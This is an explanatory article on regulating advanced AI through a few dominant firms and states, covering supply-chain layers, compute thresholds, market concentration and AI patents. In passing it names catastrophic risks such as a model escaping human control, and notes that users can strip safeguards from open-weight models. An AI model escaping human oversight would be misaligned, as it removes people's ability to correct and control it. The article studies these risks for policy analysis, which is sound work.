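# Regulating advanced AI by targeting a few dominant firms and states

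## What does it mean to regulate AI through a few firms and states?

Targeted regulation means placing duties or restrictions on a few actors, whom a law names or defines by size, in order to influence a whole field. In artificial intelligence (AI), a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and a handful of others supply the chips. If these companies determine how AI develops, a regulator can regulate them alone and still shape what thousands of other businesses, universities and hobbyists use and build on.

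The same reasoning applies to states. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, places the largest AI firms in five jurisdictions: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. An agreement among a few governments could therefore, in principle, achieve much of what a treaty with nearly two hundred signatories would. A state that is the regulator in one scheme may also be the target in another, as when one government stops the sale of chips to another country's AI industry.

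### How developers make and serve a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions built from layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training improves the model's outputs by adjusting billions of weights. The model learns its abilities this way rather than having them written in by hand. Everything it has learned is stored in the weights, which fit in files that anyone with access can copy.

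The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training. People rate the model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer, or a program checks its solutions to maths and coding problems and rewards the correct ones. Finally, engineers combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts models such as GPT-5 behind a chat interface with web access and links to other applications. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds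 of millions of dollars.

Every question a user then asks makes the model run again, which is called inference. One inference uses very little computing compared with a training run, but popular models answer so many questions that inference takes up most of the computing in AI, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that because a developer pays a large sum once and a small sum per use, its average cost falls as it gains customers, so a newcomer has to sell at scale to compete. Newer "reasoning" models complicate this a little because they write out intermediate steps before answering. This takes more computing per answer, and the models' ability depends partly on how much computing they get at that point.

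What a developer does with a model's weights, its trained parameters, matters a great deal to a regulator. If the developer keeps them on servers it controls and gives customers access over the internet through an application programming interface (API), it can monitor how people use the model, refuse some users, and change or withdraw the model. If it instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily. Even a closed model's capabilities can be partly copied through distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" without needing access to the teacher's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

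Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models look for something they can count, and the usual choice is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rough estimate takes one line of multiplication. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, gets 40% of that speed in practice, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

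20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

A threshold is the amount of compute, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models. This developer would have stayed under it, but would have crossed it with another 45 days of training. The FLOP count is a proxy for what lawmakers care about, which is what the model can do. Sastry and colleagues defend it by citing "scaling laws", the finding that a model's general performance improves smoothly and predictably with compute, data and size. They add that these laws are much less reliable for predicting performance on any particular task.

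### From chip to user

Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, describe five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many purposes) and applications. For example, a lawyer in Madrid who asks a contract-checking program whether a clause is enforceable depends on at least six companies besides the one that sells the program. The seller has no model of its own, so the program sends the question through an API to a frontier developer's model. That model runs in a data centre owned by a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Nvidia probably designed the data centre's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a South Korean firm such as SK Hynix may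 have supplied the memory.

Frost and colleagues find that the largest American and Chinese firms operate in most or all of these layers, some selling to others and some building only for their own use. A regulator that acts on one of these firms may therefore affect several layers at once, intentionally or not. Specialists in the lower layers, such as TSMC and ASML, are more obvious candidates for a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that restricting them restricts everyone who depends on them.

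### The argument in five premises

The argument for targeted regulation needs all of the following:

1. Fewness: the important actors are few, and a regulator can identify them.
2. Authority: some authority has power over them.
3. Influence: their conduct determines most of what happens elsewhere in the field.
4. Irreplaceability: others cannot take their place quickly.
5. Good use: the authority is competent, and uses its power for the purpose it states.

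If all five premises hold, an authority can steer the field by regulating a few firms and states. But someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and thought them independent, would give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8^5). The premises are surely not independent, and each can be partly true, so this figure deserves little weight. It is still a reason to check each premise separately before accepting the conclusion.

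Regulating AI through a few firms and states fails if many developers produce capable models. It also fails if the leading developers are few but keep changing, because a law that names this year's leaders won't cover next year's new ones. Even one developer that trains in secret is a problem.

A regulator can't control the important companies if they are outside its jurisdiction, can move out of it, or are strong enough to defy it. In *Power and Governance in the Age of AI*, the AI Now Institute asks whether any single nation could restrain the large technology firms, which have more economic power than many nations.

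Regulating AI through a few leading firms and states fails if the rest of the field does not follow them. The harms that matter might come from small specialised models, such as one that a laboratory trains on biological data with little compute, or from careless use in hospitals and banks that developers' policies do not cover. A regulator could then completely control the leaders but do little to prevent those harms.

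A dominant developer is irreplaceable only for as long as rivals need to match it. Suppose a government bars a developer from selling its best model. If customers can switch to an equally good rival within a month, the ban mostly changes who earns the money. If rivals need three years to catch up, the ban delays access to that level of capability by three years. Whether that is long enough depends on the purpose. A few months may be enough to fix a security flaw but useless for permanently preventing access to a dangerous capability. Distillation, open-weight releases and cheaper training methods would all shorten the delay.

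Governments can regulate AI badly because they lack expertise or because they have the wrong motives. An agency without engineers may write rules that miss the danger or are out of date by the time they take effect. A capable agency may use its powers to reward friendly companies and punish critics. The regulated firms may shape the rules or the regulator to suit their own interests, which is known as regulatory capture. A government may also regulate too little on purpose. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that countries have an incentive to do this to outcompete their rivals.

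### Three routes from the few to the many

A regulator with power over the leaders still has to choose how to use it, and the premises bear differently on each route.

Regulation can bind the actor directly. The law requires a frontier developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, or to report accidents, and the developer complies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour a version in which the duties attach to the company and cover its conduct as a whole, including how it guards its technical secrets. Direct binding changes only what the bound company does, which may be enough for some dangers. If the danger is that thieves will steal a developer's weights, or that its engineers will lose control of a model inside the company, the regulator needs that developer to behave well and need not worry much about Influence.

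Spillover happens when a rule's effect on the actors it binds changes the behaviour of actors it does not bind. If a law makes a developer remove a dangerous ability from the model it sells everywhere, the applications that run on that model lose the ability too, including in countries without such a law. Rivals may adopt the developer's testing methods, and foreign governments may copy the statute. The regulator cannot order any of this, so it has to rely on Influence being true.

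Denial at a chokepoint means cutting a target off from something it needs and cannot get elsewhere. The legal order goes to the supplier, and the target may be a company or country outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Writing about networks outside AI, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that some global networks have hubs through which most traffic passes, and that a state with authority over the hubs can watch the traffic or cut an adversary off from it. The state also needs domestic institutions that allow it to do so. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both with the messaging network that banks use for transfers. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but had no institutions for shutting other states out.

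The favoured chokepoint in AI is the chip, because it is a physical object. Only one company can use its computing power at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which anyone can easily copy once it is published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues add that inspectors can count chips, and that most of the data centres housing them in bulk are hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. A supplier can also have an effect without refusing a sale. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a theoretical study of compute pricing, concludes that a supplier with market power can influence how much care its customers take over safety. Regulating through chips depends heavily on Irreplaceability, because cutting off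 the supply only delays a target that can find or build another source.

### Three aims

People who agree on a route may have different goals. Some want to reduce catastrophic risk, such as the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Others want to limit market power, so that a few firms cannot set prices and terms for everyone else. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* shares this second goal, and its proposals include utility-style regulation and public alternatives to private services. Governments often also want national advantage, with more computing power at home and less in the hands of rivals. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that American policy debate has concentrated on safe use, on building domestic infrastructure and on limiting China's,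 and has paid comparatively little attention to market competition. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* also treats market structure as a question in addition to AI risk.

The aims are easy to confuse because they involve many of the same companies, but a measure that serves one can damage another. Suppose two frontier developers agree to pause if either one's model crosses an agreed danger line. The pact might well reduce catastrophic risk, but it is also an agreement between competitors to limit output, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case, even a weak one, may deter developers from cooperating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination existing law permits.

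## How concentrated is advanced AI?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of a market, and economists usually measure it in one of two ways. The four-firm share adds up the market shares of the four largest firms. If five firms hold 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a market, the four-firm share is 95%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share. For the same five firms:

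40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850

The HHI ranges from close to zero in a market of countless tiny firms to 10,000 in a monopoly. Squaring gives the largest firms extra weight, so the HHI can differ between markets with the same four-firm share. Four firms with 20% each have a combined share of 80%, and so do four firms with 65%, 5%, 5% and 5%, but their squared shares add up to 1,600 in the first case and 4,300 in the second. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is about 3.5 in the five-firm example. The US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800, according to their 2023 merger guidelines.

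Antitrust agencies use concentration measures such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to judge whether firms could raise prices. Policymakers who want to regulate AI through a few firms need to know how many companies a law must cover before the rest can be safely ignored. A company with 2% of a market adds only 4 points to the HHI, but if it can train a model that helps people make biological weapons, it matters to them about as much as the market leader.

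### Machines, chips and data centres

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and had the highest revenue of any chip equipment maker in 2025, at $27.5 billion. ASML has competitors only in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology, where *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* lists Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China.

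China is trying to build its own lithography machines. *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) describes the start of domestic production of immersion DUV machines as a potential turning point. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at only five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130, and reports that a Chinese EUV prototype has not produced any chips. In October, after China had announced further progress on EUV, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still placed China well behind ASML.

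Foundries are factories that use these machines to make chips for other companies. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4%, and UMC, also of Taiwan, 3.9%. TSMC's share was 71% three quarters earlier (TrendForce, 2025). These figures cover chips for phones, cars and televisions as well as for AI, so they probably understate how much AI depends on TSMC. They also leave out the chips Intel makes for itself. This omission matters more than it used to, because Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest "2nm" process in early 2026, before TSMC did (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026).

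One AI chip may do several times the work of another, so *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, counts chips in H100 equivalents. A chip's H100 equivalent is the number of 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second, divided by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these shipments by chip designer for the last quarter of 2025: Nvidia 2.96 million H100 equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Huawei is Chinese and the rest are American.

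Nvidia's share of that total is 65.5%. Its share of the chips for sale is about 89%, which excludes Google and Amazon because in 2025 they kept their chips in their own data centres and rented out time on them. GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2'26 AIP Quarterly Update report* counts 151 companies that offer AI processors, many of them for cars, robots and small devices. Epoch AI nonetheless estimates that the five large designers account for the great majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

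Cloud computing is the least concentrated of the hardware layers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for business spending on cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4% each. Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time. The top three together had 61%, down from 63% a year earlier. Their share had risen slowly for two years before that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

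The HHI and the number of equal-sized firms in the table below are calculated from these shares.

| Layer | What the figure measures | Four largest firms | Four-firm share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Suppliers, 2025 (TechInsights) | ASML only (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chip manufacture | Foundry revenue, Q2 2026 (TrendForce) | TSMC and UMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 88% | about 5,350 | 1.9 |
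| AI chip design | Computing power shipped by five designers, Q4 2025 (Voronoi) | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (all US) | 97% | about 4,800 | 2.1 |
| Cloud | Business spending, Q3 2026 (Haranas) | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (all US) | 65% | about 1,350 | 7.4 |

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud spending, which is a poor guide to who controls AI computing because it includes ordinary websites and databases and excludes the chips that companies such as Meta keep for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The Chinese figure omits smuggled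 chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant, but far too small to close the gap.

### Developers and their customers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five frontier developers with the most computing power. All five belong to American companies, although DeepMind began in Britain. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts for a social media feed.

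The best evidence concerns OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that this capacity represented 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million. These estimates amount to only 10% to 15% of the AI compute then in operation. The estimates for Google and Meta are much weaker because both companies divide their chips between frontier models and other work, and outsiders can only guess at the split.

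This bears on the premise of Influence. A law binding the five frontier developers would cover the most capable American models but less than half of AI computing. Binding the five largest chip owners instead would cover about 71%, including most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

The developers' share of computing power is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. But they would run into a limit before then, because companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and chip production may not expand fast enough.

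Shares of users and revenue are harder to measure, and they change quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI had a clear lead in both. During the first three months of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and by May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion. Accounting differences also make revenue harder to compare. When a customer buys access to an Anthropic model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue. Before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of such payments when they came through Microsoft, as Epoch AI explains. An HHI based on company revenue would therefore be misleading.

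### Why so few firms lead, and why they still compete

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) attributes much of the concentration to the gap between the high cost of training a model and the low cost of each use. By its figures, now two years old, the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to OpenAI's own cost. If a single model had both these costs, a developer that sold 10 million batches of 100,000 tokens would have an average cost of $14 per batch, $13 of it for training. At a billion batches, the average would fall to $1.13. The developer can also sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and travel agents, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

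Training costs have also risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used for leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer developers. For example, if customers pay developers $100 billion a year above running costs, and a place at the frontier costs $10 billion a year, ten developers can break even. If the market then doubles and the cost triples, only six can. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

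A newcomer with enough money still needs chips and people, and both are scarce. Researchers want to work with plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a new developer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from leading developers. Training more researchers takes years, and universities are losing the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

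Conversations with users supply extra training data, which may add to the leaders' advantage, but this effect is easy to exaggerate. Korinek and Vipra do not regard such data as the main source of improvement, and they cite work by Gans showing that a firm that is behind can benefit more than the leader when data has diminishing returns. ChatGPT users also gain little when other people join, unlike members of a social network. Feedback from AI-assisted programming could matter more, because a developer whose internal model is the best at programming can use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead.

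With all these forces at work, one might have expected a near-monopoly by now. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 did have a clear technical lead. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra report, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without needing any technical test. OpenAI's top model scored 1,340 there and Google's 1,303. The leaderboard uses the Elo formula from chess, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

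1 / (1 + 10^(−difference in scores / 400))

With a 37-point lead, OpenAI's model has only a 55.3% chance of winning. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

Their most striking example of a successful newcomer was xAI, which reached the leaderboard's top three within 17 months of its founding. They took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. That condition now looks harder to meet. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, and xAI has agreed to rent its entire first large data centre and part of its second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Epoch AI also sees the industry trending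 towards consolidation around OpenAI and Anthropic.

A market with only a few firms can still have fierce price competition. But the leading firms can change. A statute that named the leading developers in early 2023 would have missed xAI, which did not yet exist.

### Which countries the leaders come from

Lippoldt (2024), in *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge*, made an early attempt to count leading AI companies by country. He began with the 2,500 companies that spent the most on research and development in 2021 and selected those that appeared in a trade publication's list of AI companies, the broker Schwab's AI research, or the bank HSBC's coverage of Chinese AI firms. He then compared the selection with the membership lists of two industry groups, one centred on the United States and one on China, and added six companies, including Apple and Samsung.

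This left 57 companies, of which 38 were American, eight Chinese and five from the European Union. The American companies accounted for about two-thirds of the group's $264 billion in R&D spending, and the Chinese ones for just under a fifth. Lippoldt also examined start-ups worth at least $1 billion. Of the 22 he classed as AI leaders, 18 were American, two Chinese and two British. Ten of the American ones came from the San Francisco and San Jose area.

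These results are now dated, and Lippoldt called them illustrative. Amazon is missing because of gaps in the R&D data. The list covers companies for which AI matters commercially, including Duolingo, which teaches languages, and Shutterstock, which sells stock images, so it is weak evidence of who can train a frontier model. Two of the three sources he used to pick companies were American, which may have raised the count of American companies. Still, the later figures on chip ownership show an even larger American lead.

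Lippoldt recommended regulatory coherence, which is quite different from targeted regulation. He wanted governments to align their rules on safety, transparency and data, with help from a designated international body, because he worried that conflicting national rules would slow the spread of useful AI from the few places that produce it and weaken the incentive to innovate. Concentration alone isn't enough to decide whether governments should restrain the leaders or make it easier for everyone else to use what they build.

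### How long would the regulator's list be?

Only one company makes EUV machines. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, do the most advanced chip manufacturing, and a cautious regulator would also include SMIC. Five chip designers supply most AI computing power. Data centres have many owners, but the five largest American ones hold most AI chips. These companies are in several countries, so even though they are few, one government may not have authority over all of them.

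Frontier developers are also few enough to list today: the five American ones and a handful of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The regulator would have to keep updating the list and decide how far below the frontier to go, since Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's open-weight models not far behind in quality. Nobody could list all the businesses and individuals who adapt such models or build applications on them.

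The list may also grow as more countries build their own AI industries. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, accepts that the United States and China still have most of the research, investment, computing power, talent and patents. It argues that four trends could produce a multipolar field:

- Governments are spending heavily on defence, including on AI with both civilian and military uses, which could help industries in countries such as Ukraine, Israel and South Korea to mature.
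- AI companies are working more closely with their own militaries, which makes other countries more suspicious of them.
- Governments want "sovereign AI" that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.
- Investors doubt that spending on frontier models will pay off, and a crash could shift attention to cheaper open-source models.

Bego calls these conclusions speculative, and the sums involved give some reason to doubt them. Venture capitalists invested $7.7 billion in defence start-ups in the United States and Europe in the first ten months of 2025. The large American cloud and technology companies spent over $300 billion on infrastructure that year, about forty times as much. Bego's argument is stronger for the spread and application of AI, where a country can do well with adequate models, than for the frontier. Sovereign AI could weaken targeted regulation even if it produces no new frontier developers,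 because a government with its own data centres and an adequate model has less to lose when another government restricts the leading developers.

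## Who holds AI patents, and can regulators use them to steer development?

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application date. In return, the inventor has to publish a description of how the invention works. If a few companies held patents on methods that every advanced AI system needs, a regulator might be able to steer the whole field by controlling how those companies used their patents.

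A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't give the owner permission to use it. If a university patents a way of training neural networks and a start-up patents an improvement to it, the start-up can't use its own improvement without a licence from the university. The start-up also has to obey the other laws that apply to its product, just as the owner of a drug patent still needs approval to sell the drug. Patent law doesn't require owners to build their inventions, or to build them safely if they do.

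Patents are also national. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, explain that inventors must apply separately in each country where they want protection. A patent holder cannot use a patent from one country to sue over infringement in another. But a foreign patent counts as "prior art", meaning evidence that an invention isn't new, so it can prevent someone else from patenting the same invention elsewhere. Filings in different countries for the same invention form a patent family, and analysts often count families so that an invention filed in five countries is counted once.

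### Many owners in a few countries

In *Owning the Intelligence*, Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025) mapped the AI patents granted worldwide between 2010 and 2023. They started with a dataset from Stanford University's AI Index team, which identifies AI patents by keywords in their text and the classification codes patent offices assign. They then matched the patents to a commercial database of companies to find each applicant's country, industry and parent company. The database had no applicant information for about 17% of the patents.

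Applicants in China received 220,463 patents, those in the United States 80,371, those in South Korea 38,054 and those in Japan 36,436. The whole European Union received 16,689, less than half of Japan's total. The HHI works for countries as well as for firms. The paper's totals add up to roughly 414,000 patents, so the four leading countries contribute:

53.2² + 19.4² + 9.2² + 8.8² ≈ 2,830 + 376 + 85 + 77 ≈ 3,370

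All other countries together add fewer than ten points, so AI patents are about as concentrated as they would be if three countries each held a third.

Ownership by company, in contrast, is widely spread. About 50,700 companies, universities and other bodies hold at least one of these patents. IBM has the most, with 9,138, followed by Tencent with 4,580, Baidu with 4,372, Samsung with 3,737, Google with 3,331 and Microsoft with 2,863. The four largest holders have about 5% of the total, and the twenty largest have about 14%. The HHI across applicants would be below 50 even if every holder outside the top twenty were as large as the twentieth. That is equivalent to more than 200 equal-sized owners, compared with about two for the chip foundries in the previous section.

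These figures slightly understate concentration because they treat some subsidiaries as separate applicants. Baidu appears twice in the top twenty, and its two entries together would put it in second place. Multinationals are 23% of the patent holders but have 56% of the patents. They average 20 patents each, while companies that operate in one country average fewer than five. But 11,505 multinationals are far too many for a regulator to supervise individually. Six of the top twenty applicants are Chinese universities, which a law aimed at dominant companies would probably not cover.

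China's lead also shrinks when patents are judged by influence as well as volume. Patents cite earlier patents, and analysts use these citations as a rough measure of how much later inventors built on earlier work. American AI patents received 1,147,971 citations, nearly 47% of the world total, and Chinese ones received 651,202, about 27%. Nine-tenths of the citations to Chinese patents came from other Chinese patents, while a third of the citations to American patents came from abroad. About 37% of Chinese patents had no citations, compared with 15% of American ones. Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that American patents are better on average, but caution that newer patents have had less time to collect citations and that different measures of patent quality often disagree.

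### Few patents at the frontier

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, tracks patents on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) reports that newly published patent families in this field doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. The largest owner is SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment company, with 2,985 families. Three Chinese companies come next: Tencent with 2,702, the insurer Ping An with 2,240 and Baidu with 1,902. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, is sixth.

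SoftBank, Ping An and State Grid are not frontier developers, though SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors and has begun developing a Japanese-language model. The table compares the companies that train leading models. The counts of American applications come from the patent data company IFI Claims, as reported in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) and Digital Science's *IFI CLAIMS*.

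| Developer | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 (WIPO) | US AI patent applications in 2025 (Axios, Digital Science) |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 1,083 | 671 |
| Alibaba | 805 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 filings of all kinds | 27 |
| Anthropic | Outside the top 25 | 7 |
| Meta | Outside the top 25 | Not reported |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Outside the top 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Outside the top 25 | 0 |

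Of the five American frontier developers, only Google is among the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents. Sony, in 25th place, has 349 patent families. Meta does own many patents on AI more broadly. In 2020 Calvin and Leung listed it, then named Facebook, among the field's prolific patent holders.

WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving quickly. OpenAI's few patents cover product features such as text editing and image generation, not the basic design of its models. A trade secret is valuable information that a company protects by keeping it confidential. It has no expiry date, but it gives no protection against a rival who discovers it independently. Secrecy suits a developer whose models run on its own servers, where outsiders cannot see how they work. If the developer applied for a patent instead, the patent office would usually publish its method after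 18 months, and the developer would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method on the rival's own servers.

Developers also give away much of their research. Calvin and Leung describe how Apple, known for its secrecy, had trouble recruiting machine learning researchers who wanted to publish their work, and in 2017 launched a journal for them. Google gives away its TensorFlow software partly because it hopes that people who build with it will rent Google's computers. Anyone may use a published method unless the publisher has also patented it. Patents therefore give a regulator little control over much of the knowledge behind a frontier model, because that knowledge is either secret or free to use.

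### What the counts leave out

Most of the patents in these totals have no legal force outside one country. WIPO finds that only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 had filings in two or more jurisdictions, largely because Chinese applicants tend to file at home. Alibaba has 805 families but made only four US applications in 2025. Some owners will probably extend their newer patents abroad. Until they do, they cannot enforce patents filed only in China against a developer in California, although those patents may prevent that developer from patenting the same idea.

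The patents also vary in quality. According to Calvin and Leung, most Chinese technology patents are "utility models", which require a smaller inventive step, receive a lighter examination and last ten years. Chinese researchers can also receive government money for filing, whatever the merit of the invention. Owners let 61% of Chinese utility models and 37% of the stricter "invention patents" lapse early, compared with 15% of patents in the United States. Utility models do not fully explain China's lead, however. *Mapping technological innovation dynamics in artificial intelligence domains* (Liu, Shapira and colleagues, 2021) excluded them and still found that China had 41% of the world's AI patent applications, about twice the share of Japan or the United States.

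Companies often file patents defensively, so that they can sue back if a rival sues them. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer who compared this to "mutually assured destruction". Google had learned how expensive patent fights could be from its smartphone dispute with Apple, when each company spent more on patent litigation in 2011 than on research and development. Google also spent $12 billion on Motorola that year, mainly for its patents, according to market analysts. A large portfolio may therefore be better evidence that a company expects lawsuits than that it leads in research.

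One company's filings can change a country's ranking. Japan's inventors went from 398 generative AI patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025 and overtook South Korea's, mostly because of SoftBank. SoftBank had filed almost all of its applications in 2023, so the change appeared in the public record about two years late.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as an AI patent. Liu and colleagues review two earlier studies covering 2000 to 2016. One searched a single patent class and found about 13,500 granted AI patents, while the other searched for 49 keywords and found about 56,000.

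In *Is There an AI Cold War?*, Bryson and Malikova (2021) tested the claim that the United States and China are the only powers that matter in AI and that Europe must side with one of them. They had noticed people using this claim to argue against European regulation. They listed the companies that had registered at least two patents with WIPO in 2019 in a class that covers many AI methods. They then added each listed company's market value in September 2020 and compared the United States, China, the European Economic Area (EEA) and the rest of the world.

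American companies had far more patents and market value than companies in China, the European Economic Area (EEA) and the rest of the world combined. The EEA had about as many patents as China, and the rest of the world had more than both together. Bryson and Malikova concluded that the evidence did not support the idea of a contest between two powers, and that American companies had little to fear from European regulation.

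Bryson and Malikova's method probably reduced China's total a great deal. It counts only internationally registered patents, which excludes inventions that Chinese applicants protect only at home, and it leaves out public research institutes, with one exception, which removes China's heavily patenting universities. Counting all grants, as Santarlasci and colleagues do, favours China because it includes what Bryson and Malikova filter out. Market value is also flawed, because it depends on whether a company has chosen to sell shares to the public and on what investors currently like. In 2020 it would have missed OpenAI entirely. Bryson and Malikova acknowledge that both measures are imperfect and do not claim to have disproved the existence of a new cold war, but they show how easily the choice of measure can make one appear to exist. Figures for chips and data centres are much better evidence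 of who can build a frontier model today than either patents or share prices.

### Seven ways to use a patent

Patents might still be useful to a regulator if the legal powers attached to them were strong enough.

| Lever | Who can use it | On whom | How fast | Used for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Patent owners | Anyone who needs the invention where the patent applies | Weeks to write, often years to enforce | Yes, to discourage patent lawsuits |
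| Patent pools | Several owners together | Members and applicants | About a year to set up | Yes, since April 2026 |
| Standard-essential patents | Owners and standards bodies | Everyone who follows the standard | Years | Not yet |
| Compulsory licences | Governments and courts | Patent owners | Months or years | No known case |
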